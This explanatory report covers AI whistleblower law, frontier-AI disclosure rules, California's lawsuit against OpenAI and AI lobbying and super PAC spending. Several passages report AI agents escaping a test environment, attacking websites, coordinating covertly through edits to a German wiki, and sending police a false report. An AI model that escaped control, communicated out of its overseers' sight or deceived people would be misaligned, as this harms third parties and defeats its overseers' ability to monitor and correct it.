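Before the three researchers had given their side, Charlie Bullock of LawAI argued that the law does not protect disclosures to outside safety groups and probably should not. He had no firm opinion on the firings because he did not know what the researchers had shared or with whom. He added that the lack of legal protection did not necessarily make it "right or acceptable" for OpenAI to fire them.

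One difficulty with protecting such disclosures is deciding which groups would count as AI safety organisations. Anyone, including a competitor or a foreign intelligence service, can call a group one. A company that could not dismiss someone for sending model designs to such a group would struggle to protect those designs. OpenAI has some reason to worry about its own staff because, according to Free Press Journal, police have arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

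The researchers reply that outside evaluators need candid contact with staff to do their work. Korbak and colleagues argue that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that close communication was essential to building trust with the evaluators. An evaluator with six days inside a company may not know which records exist. If employees answer only the exact question asked, and only after a lawyer has approved the answer, the evaluator may never learn that more revealing records were available.

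OpenAI had publicly endorsed closer contact with independent evaluators. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "employee-like access" for them a great idea. Later that month its president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI fired the staff two days later, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. They accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. All three support AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral.

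OpenAI's actions aren't necessarily contradictory. A bank can welcome auditors and still forbid its staff to send them customer records by private text message. But the bank has to tell its staff which channels to use, and the researchers say OpenAI was still writing its rules during the investigation. OpenAI insists that its policies were clear. It could support that claim by publishing the relevant passages, which would reveal nothing about its models.

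Bullock's argument is persuasive for groups that an employee picks privately, but much weaker for an evaluator that the company has invited in. A law could protect employees who truthfully answer such an evaluator's questions, within the scope of the evaluation, without protecting disclosures to every nonprofit. Such a law would probably have covered much of Korbak's contact with METR, if his account is right. It might also have covered the Greenblatt chats, depending on when they took place and what they were about, since Redwood had also had access to OpenAI.

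### The response from Congress

Within days, Casar wrote that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" and asked what it was hiding. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions, due by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, Constantin reported.

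OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly. The lawmakers could not force it to, because compelling a reply generally takes a committee subpoena, and individual members of Congress have no such power. A voluntary answer may contain little, as an earlier exchange suggests. Rep. Greg Casar said in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both supplied some information in response to his August request, but that neither had been as open as he had asked.

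In their October letter, the lawmakers pointed out that OpenAI's 31 August reply to Congress had not mentioned warnings from two of its employees. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, the two had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the lawmakers, who cited The New York Times, the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

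Those two employees went to people with the authority to fix the problem, as the law encourages. If they were covered employees and reasonably foresaw a catastrophe, SB 53 would have protected their jobs, but it would not have required the executives to slow the tests. Congress apparently learned of the warnings from a newspaper.

The lawmakers call the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". The label has no legal effect, though it may be fair in everyday English. It could also mislead other employees into thinking that the law protects them if they share safety information with an outside group.

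### The January dismissal and the problem of a second reason

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had already fired one internal critic, its vice president of product policy, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, and had told colleagues that she doubted the company's safeguards against child-exploitation material. OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false", and the company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

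Anyone in that position who wanted to sue under section 1102.5 would first have to identify a protected report. Warning a superior that the safeguards would let through illegal images of children might qualify, if the employee had reasonable cause to expect a violation, but telling colleagues that a legal product is a bad idea does not.

Even if she shows that her report contributed to the decision, OpenAI could still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her over the discrimination complaint alone. The complaint might be honest, and the executives might also have welcomed it. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI would have fired her over the same complaint if she had supported adult mode.

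The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other executives after similar complaints, when this complaint arrived, and what the decision-makers wrote to one another. OpenAI holds nearly all of this evidence, and much of it concerns other people's private employment records. A journalist can report that an executive objected to a product and later lost her job. That sequence is suspicious, but the same sequence would occur if the company had investigated a real complaint against her and acted on it.

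The October case is in one respect even harder for the employees. In the January case, OpenAI's stated reason was discrimination, which has nothing to do with opposing a product, so a court could ask whether that reason was genuine. In October, OpenAI's stated reason is the communication itself. A court could accept Korbak's claim that OpenAI fired him over the way he talked to METR and still rule for the company, because no statute protects talking to METR.

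One useful argument for the researchers is that OpenAI's explanation for dismissing them has changed. Courts often treat changing explanations as a sign that an employer is hiding its real reason. OpenAI's public explanation has stayed much the same, but the three describe hearing different reasons in private. If OpenAI's internal records contain yet another reason, the researchers' case would be stronger. A written explanation at the time would have made it easier to check whether the reasons changed.

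### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Resigning avoids the problem of proving why a company fired someone. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused the two companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed the warning and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

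New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin then invited Coxon to a hearing on 5 October. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) listed representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among the other expected witnesses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to attend after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. Coxon has since repeated his warning in testimony, according to CBS News.

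Coxon did not need a whistleblower law to do this. He had already given up his job, and Anthropic has renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, so he could probably criticise it without losing money he had earned. He drew attention to the issue, but there is no good evidence yet that he changed a law or a company's plans. Sanders already wanted AI regulation, and the summer's break-ins had alarmed politicians before Coxon resigned.

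Coxon also had to speak in general terms. A confidentiality agreement still applies after a researcher resigns, so he usually cannot publish the test result that persuaded him to leave. Coxon's reported warnings concerned the companies' priorities and the power of future systems. None of them relied on a secret document, so his audience had to decide whether to trust his judgement.

The federal trade secrets immunity still covers someone who resigns and then discloses a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government agency to report a suspected violation. It would not cover reading the same secret aloud at a public council hearing. New York's section 740 treats an elected city council as a public body, so it could help a New York researcher whose former employer retaliated over testimony, for example by threatening his next job. But it does not permit him to publish trade secrets.

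Resigning also ends an employee's access to new information. Coxon can describe what he saw until September, but he cannot check whether Anthropic later fixed it. A covered employee who stays can report through SB 53's internal channel, and the company must then provide monthly updates on its response.

Menin has sponsored a bill that would give whistleblowers part of the fines or penalties that AI companies pay after a reported violation. The money could make up for some of the salary and unvested shares they lose by leaving. Coxon would not have received any for his public warning, because he accused the companies of recklessness rather than of breaking a particular rule.

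### Whether colleagues became more willing to speak

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals, and how OpenAI communicated about them, had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang went further, warning on X that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". This fear is plausible, because someone who sees a colleague escorted out for conduct that seemed normal a month earlier has good reason to be careful. But the three were trying to defend their reputations and change OpenAI's policy, and they did not name any colleague who had decided to stay silent.

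A little evidence from Anthropic points the other way, since the two employees who publicly agreed with Coxon took an avoidable risk. But they may have been ready to speak anyway, and people who were frightened by the controversy would not have posted about it. Coxon also left voluntarily and became famous, which teaches colleagues something different from seeing three critics fired.

The comparison between the companies is also imperfect. OpenAI's staff had been outspoken before October, and 394 of them had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, named after a term that Wang had coined. Fewer signatures on the next petition would be some evidence of fear, but might also mean that fewer people agreed with it.

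OpenAI could collect more useful evidence by counting internal safety reports before and after 1 October and by asking staff in an anonymous survey whether they had held back a concern. The California attorney general's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will probably not be an adequate substitute, because they combine reports from different companies and so could hide a sharp drop at one of them.

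## What AI companies must disclose about safety

California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most capable models to put some of their safety practices in writing. California's and the EU's rules are in force, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Critics can read what the law makes a company publish without help from an insider, but much of the information goes only to officials.

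| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Summary of training data; sometimes summaries of safety documents |
| Officials only | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days or 24 hours; summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Technical documents on request; risk assessments; serious incidents |
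| What companies may withhold from the public | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same | Trade secrets and other confidential business information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

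### California: companies must keep the promises they publish

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and was the first state law specifically about frontier AI safety and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The most useful document it requires, for critics, is the safety framework, which a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and prominently publish under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model is dangerously capable, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects the model's weights.

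The California Legislature let companies choose their own danger thresholds and safeguards, but a large developer that breaks a promise in its framework violates the law. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because it is harder to show that a company failed to "take appropriate measures" than that it skipped a particular test it had promised to run before release. A company may weaken its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and explain it, so critics can compare the versions.

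Frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The report must cover basics such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

Companies may redact these documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full version for five years. A critic can therefore see that something is missing, and the attorney general can try to obtain the original.

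The remaining documents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Because the 15 days start at discovery, a company that monitors its models badly may report an incident long after it happens.

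Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the office. The office must review reports from the companies but does not have to review those from the public. Journalists cannot obtain the companies' reports through public records requests. The office's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will be anonymised.

SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Act sets no penalty if they don't.

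### New York and the European Union

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended version closely resembles SB 53. Its main improvement is that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. They report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A company that operates in both states will often have to tell New York well before California's deadline. The new office can also write further rules, so New York could add disclosures without passing another law. The Act also penalises false statements, and the state attorney general enforces it, as in California.

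The EU's rules carry much larger penalties but require companies to publish less. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content used to train it, which helps copyright holders more than safety critics. The main safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, falls in this category. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

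A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They need to publish summaries of these documents only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive material.

For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum EU fine would be €600 million. The AI Office can also fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information. The Act gives businesses that build on a model a formal right to complain about its provider. Nonprofits have no equivalent right, but they can write to the AI Office or try to interest the Act's panel of independent scientists, which can issue a formal alert.

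### The Midas Project's complaint

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. It alleged that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without promised safeguards. OpenAI had subpoenaed the group the year before.

The argument began with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), this safety framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk level, but the Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before releasing it.

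A critic can use the same method on any large developer. The most useful promises to check are those that require a particular safeguard once a model has a particular capability. If the company's report on a new model shows that it has the capability, the critic can look for the safeguard. If the safeguard seems to be missing, the critic can complain to the attorney general, the only official who can seek penalties under SB 53.

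OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work for long periods without human help. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had tried to clarify this in the safety report it published with the model.

The timing of that clarification weakens OpenAI's reply, because the published rule was still ambiguous when the company was deciding whether the model was ready for release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion first. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said a breach would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires companies to write their own plans, follow them, and describe them honestly.

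OpenAI's reading may be correct, and a court might hesitate to fine a company for a reasonable interpretation of unclear text. But SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith covers only what a company says about its conduct, not a failure to follow its framework. If a court preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have broken the law even if it sincerely believed its own.

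The attorney general's office told Fortune it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". No finding or penalty on the allegation appears to be public. SB 53 does not require the attorney general to respond to complaints, so critics may never learn whether anyone investigated theirs.

The complaint made OpenAI explain how it interprets its promise. If OpenAI later releases a model with both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, critics can hold it to that interpretation.

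### Agents on a German wiki

People can compare a company's promises with its conduct only if they know about that conduct. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German programming wiki, in May and June 2026 and appeared to be using it to coordinate with one another. Outsiders did not notice until late August.

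*Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reported that two outside researchers had found the edits by searching the open web, and that OpenAI had known about the incident without disclosing it. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) said the company had stayed quiet for weeks. In early September, OpenAI confirmed the incident and promised that within weeks it would publish a framework for disclosing such events.

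OpenAI may not have broken any disclosure rule. There is no sign that the wiki edits hurt anyone, so they would probably be a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Even then, OpenAI would have had to tell the Office of Emergency Services, not the public. According to Constantin's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026), the EU code that OpenAI signed has reporting deadlines, but none for this kind of event.

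A company may reasonably delay disclosure if it needs time to find the cause of an incident, or if an early announcement could help hackers copy the method. These reasons are weaker here because the edits were already on a public website. The people who ran the wiki also had an interest in knowing who was responsible.

OpenAI has since told more of the organisations affected by its agents. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside entities by 30 September. It sent them where its models had bypassed a third party's security, might have disrupted an online service, or had otherwise harmed a website. These criteria are much broader than SB 53's, but OpenAI chose them and can change them.

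### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and announced it the next day in his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A nonprofit can only ask a company for its internal records, but the attorney general can demand them and go to court if the company refuses.

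On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and business arms. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models under strict control and constant oversight while its agents were escaping from a flawed test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs for weeks and, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

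OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No rule required OpenAI to publish every loss of control, so omitting some was not necessarily illegal. The state's case would be stronger if OpenAI had led people to believe that the 27 incidents were the full list.

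Bonta says the investigation has so far produced little. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and of refusing to detail all the incidents it knows about. In response to the lawsuit, OpenAI said it was working to address misaligned activity by its models and that the problem affects "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Even if both claims are true, they do not address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own safeguards.

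The complaint's title lists two legal grounds. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. The title does not list SB 53, but that law could still matter because the Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice.

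The older laws suit this case better in some ways. SB 53 bans false statements only about catastrophic risk and the company's own framework, so the state might have to show how a break-in that killed nobody was connected to either. The Unfair Competition Law also covers misleading claims about ordinary cybersecurity. The state can use it to seek an order that OpenAI change its practices, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines.

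The fines are smaller, at most $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be at most $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But judges have sometimes counted each person or message involved in a deception as a separate violation. If the court found that a misleading statement had reached 100,000 people and counted each of them, the maximum would be $250 million for each defendant.

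The lawsuit also resembles the Midas Project's complaint. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted summary of the court filing. If that is right, and the framework promised the monitoring, the failure could violate SB 53's requirement that a company comply with its own framework.

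The complaint also quotes a public warning by current and former OpenAI employees that AI could soon escape human control. Whistleblower law may not protect a general warning like this, but the attorney general can still use it.

Critics can also bring their own suits under the Unfair Competition Law, as four nonprofits did against five AI companies in November. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, and they cannot collect civil penalties. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that tried to hack a university's digital library and an Anthropic model that sent the Philadelphia police a false report. It cites news stories for both, so mandatory disclosures had apparently not given the nonprofits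 a better source.

### When a reply to a critic can break the law

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their published frameworks. The ban can also apply to statements outside official reports, such as a post on X or a comment to a journalist. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

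A company's answer to a safety accusation may therefore itself break the law. When OpenAI told Fortune that the Midas Project had misread its framework, it was in effect claiming that it had complied. If that claim was materially false and OpenAI had no reasonable basis for it, making the claim could be a violation in addition to any failure to apply the safeguards. The framework's ambiguous wording probably protects OpenAI from that additional violation, even if a court eventually rejects its reading.

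SB 53's ban on false statements does not cover what a company says about its critics. Even if OpenAI had deliberately lied when it claimed that Encode had sided with Elon Musk, the ban would not have applied, because the claim was about the group's loyalties, not a catastrophic risk.

The table applies the ban to hypothetical replies from a large frontier developer, each of which the company knows is false.

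| Reply to a critic | Does SB 53 forbid it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We checked whether this model could help make nerve gas" | Yes | It describes how the company manages a catastrophic risk |
| "We followed every step of our safety framework" | Yes | It concerns compliance with the framework |
| "Our agents have never escaped a test" | Possibly | It depends on whether the escapes bear on catastrophic risk or the framework |
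| "Our chatbot never encourages self-harm" | Probably not | The harm is serious but is not a catastrophic risk under the Act |
| "Our rival pays this nonprofit to attack us" | No | It concerns the critic's funding |
| "We subpoenaed them only to gather evidence" | No | It concerns the company's motive |

Other laws may cover some of the last three. The attorney general could challenge a false claim about a chatbot under the Unfair Competition Law. A nonprofit could sue for defamation over a lie about its funding, but it would have to pay for the case itself. A well-known group might also have to prove that the company knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

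The ban also does not require a company to reply. If a nonprofit alleges that a company skipped a safety test, a false denial could cost the company $1 million, but the company can call the nonprofit a front for competitors without any risk under SB 53. A cautious lawyer might even advise the company to do this instead of answering the allegation.

Critics can make that harder by asking narrow questions, such as whether the company finished a particular test before a particular date. The company may still refuse to answer, but reporters and officials will notice. A false answer could violate SB 53. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, would then protect any employee who had good grounds for reporting it to the attorney general.

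## Lobbying and political spending: what must be filed and what an employee may reveal

SB 53 does not cover political spending, but older lobbying and election laws require companies to report some of what they spend against a bill or a candidate.

### What the reports show

| Report | What a reader can learn | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal lobbying report, quarterly | Total spending, lobbyists' names, issues, and the agencies and chambers of Congress lobbied | Campaigns aimed at the public, the company's position, and which politicians it met |
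| California lobbying report, quarterly | Payments and bills, including payments for campaigns that urge people to contact officials | The company's position and what it said in meetings |
| Federal super PAC report | Donors and payees | Who gave money to a nonprofit donor, or who received money from a payee |
| EU Transparency Register | Estimated yearly spending, the laws targeted, and large donors to nonprofits | Exact spending and most of what lobbyists said |

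The main federal law is the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Its current registration thresholds appear in *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the latest annual audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. A company with its own lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500.

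Someone counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their time for a client on lobbying over three months, which is about 104 hours for a full-time employee. A company therefore need not list on its form a chief executive who spends 60 hours a quarter talking to senators, but it must list a junior policy aide who does little else.

The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act covers contact with officials, so it leaves out most campaigns aimed at the public. A company can use paid ads to urge voters to call their senators without reporting the ads as lobbying.

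The reports also contain little detail about private meetings. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) used Anthropic's second-quarter disclosures to show that the company had lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and had met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. A critic could not tell from this what Anthropic wanted on safety standards.

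When a group registers to lobby federally, it must name any affiliated organisation that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and actively helps to plan, supervise or control it. This can expose a hidden sponsor, but because both conditions must apply, a company can avoid being named by paying for a campaign and leaving others to plan and run it.

California's law covers more. It counts money spent urging other people to contact state officials, and it applies even to companies that have no lobbyist but spend $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state decisions.

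The EU register also covers public campaigns. A nonprofit that doesn't represent commercial interests must name any donor who gives it more than €10,000 and more than 10% of its budget, so a company that secretly supplied half of a Brussels nonprofit's money ought to appear in the register. Lobbyists need to register to meet a European commissioner, and commissioners and senior officials publish lists of their meetings. But the register's administrators cannot fine anyone, and their main sanction is to remove an organisation that breaks the rules.

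An American nonprofit that buys election ads generally has to name only the donors who gave for political purposes. If it gives money to a super PAC instead, the super PAC has to report the nonprofit's name but not the names of the nonprofit's donors.

### How well lobbyists comply

GAO asks a random sample of lobbyists for documents that support what they filed. For the year to June 2025, it estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94% of quarterly reports, the issues they lobbied on for 87%, and the full list of lobbyists for 80%. About 22% of reports may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's earlier government job. Lobbyists file separate reports on their political contributions, and 7% of those left out at least one.

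Actual compliance may be worse than the audit results suggest, because the audit starts with reports that lobbyists have filed. The law does not require GAO to look for people who never registered or to check whether a report is complete. A company that spent $2 million but reported only $1 million would do well in the audit if it had receipts for the amount it reported. But lobbyists do not have to keep supporting documents, so a missing receipt does not prove that a report is false.

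Enforcement mostly means getting people to file overdue reports. Congressional officials sent federal prosecutors 12,391 referrals for missing reports covering 2016 to 2025. By December 2025, lobbyists had complied in about 46% of these cases. Many of the unresolved cases involve people who no longer lobby for the firm concerned. The Act allows civil fines of up to $200,000 and prison for people who break it knowingly and corruptly, but prosecutors reported no civil or criminal action against lobbyists in 2025.

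### What AI companies spend on lobbying

Older technology companies still spend the most. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying, Alphabet $5.3 million and Microsoft about $3 million, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Anthropic spent $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Together, these six companies paid for 324 lobbyists. Meta led the large technology companies again in the third quarter, with $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

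The newer companies' lobbying spending is rising quickly. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) put first-quarter spending at $1.6 million for Anthropic and $1 million for OpenAI, both records. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarised *Financial Times* reporting, put the first-half totals at $3.53 million and $2.22 million. By mid-year, Anthropic had already spent more than in all of 2025.

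*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the nonprofit Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's second-quarter figures for the same companies add up to only $4.4 million. The two groups must be counting differently. One possible reason is that outside lobbying firms file their own reports. A company's report should already include what it pays those firms, so adding the two would count some money twice.

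These figures cover only federal lobbying. They leave out state lobbying, most spending on public campaigns, and political donations. The donations are much larger: Anthropic's lobbying in its record quarter cost about a tenth of the $20 million it gave to an advocacy group in July.

### The AI super PACs

Leading the Future, the biggest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

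Sledge reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, the rival network that favours tighter regulation. Each network runs one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, which helps explain the contradictory ads Koltai found.

An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company had "not provided funding or any other support" to the Leading the Future network or to Build American AI, a related group, according to the AI newsletter Obsolete. Election records can show that Brockman gave his own money, but not whether he discussed the campaign with OpenAI's lobbyists. A company may legally talk to a super PAC, so a message proving they had talked would be embarrassing but not evidence of a crime. But if OpenAI's staff had worked for the super PAC on company time, the super PAC would normally have to report the value of that work as a contribution.

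Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports that Anthropic made two corporate donations totaling $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit. Sledge describes such gifts as going to a nonprofit associated with the Public First network on condition that it not use the money for elections. But Earle also reports that Public First Action gave $3 million to a PAC supporting Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act.

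Both reports may be right. The condition might cover only one of the donations, or the $3 million might have come from other donors. Even so, such a restriction limits election spending less than it seems to, because if Anthropic's money pays for a nonprofit's staff and policy work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other income on elections.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. The total of about $23 million differs from Sledge's $21.3 million, probably because the two counts include different committees or dates.

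Bores, an author of a law that Leading the Future disliked, came second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, in what CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* called a crowded race. Stan points out that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. It is hard to tell whether Leading the Future's attack ads contributed to Bores's defeat, since his supporters outspent the group by almost two to one. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

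Both networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent the most on such a race in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican Darline Graham with $4.8 million. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". A tracker that Stan cites shows that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

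Election records identified the networks' main donors, but the money was harder to trace after it left the super PACs. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog says this breaks federal disclosure rules. The Campaign Legal Center's May complaint about payments to two new companies covered $10.5 million, about a third of that sum.

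Anyone can file such a complaint with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but proving it usually takes inside information. The Campaign Legal Center had unusually direct evidence in September 2026, when it accused Donald Trump of illegally controlling the super PAC MAGA Inc., because it could quote him saying of the group, "I control it." Donors rarely admit such things publicly. The commission also needs four votes to open an investigation, and it had too few members to do so for most of 2025.

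### Advocacy groups with hidden backers

The best-documented case of unclear funding is the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which OpenAI sponsored. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the coalition's cause, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. Futurism's *Open Secrets*, relying on the *San Francisco Standard*, called the coalition a front group founded by lawyers working for OpenAI.

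The word "secret" is partly wrong. OpenAI and Common Sense Media (2026), a children's media nonprofit, publicly announced their support for the ballot measure behind the campaign on 9 January 2026, and the state filing that named OpenAI as the coalition's sponsor was also public.

The complaint that the coalition's outreach messages left out the funder is much stronger, because the charities were deciding whether to lend their names. The press was also confused. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarises an NBC Bay Area report that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, as if the two had started out separately.

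An employee who saw the outreach messages might have found them dishonest without having anything illegal to report. California has rules on labelling campaign advertisements and mass mailings, but those rules may not cover a private email asking one charity for support.

Anthropic has faced a similar accusation. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that the company's allies back organisations that warn about AI. This is a weaker charge, because an investor or friend of the company may give money out of conviction. Only a payment from Anthropic, or instructions from its staff, would show that the company was using the groups as a front. Brockman's donations to Leading the Future raise the same question about OpenAI.

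OpenAI has argued that the public should know who pays for political advocacy. It has tried to identify its critics' funders, including through subpoenas, and its attorney Ann O'Leary said this effort was about "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations", The Decoder reported. The charities that the coalition approached could reasonably have asked OpenAI for the same transparency.

### One hidden payment under three sets of facts

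A finance employee at a privately held AI company in San Francisco might find a $500,000 payment to a group running ads against the California state senator who wrote an AI safety bill. Her legal protection if she reveals it depends on how the payment was made and what the company had to report.

The ads urge people to call their legislators and oppose the bill. California counts that as lobbying, but the company has left the payment out of its quarterly report, so the filing is false.

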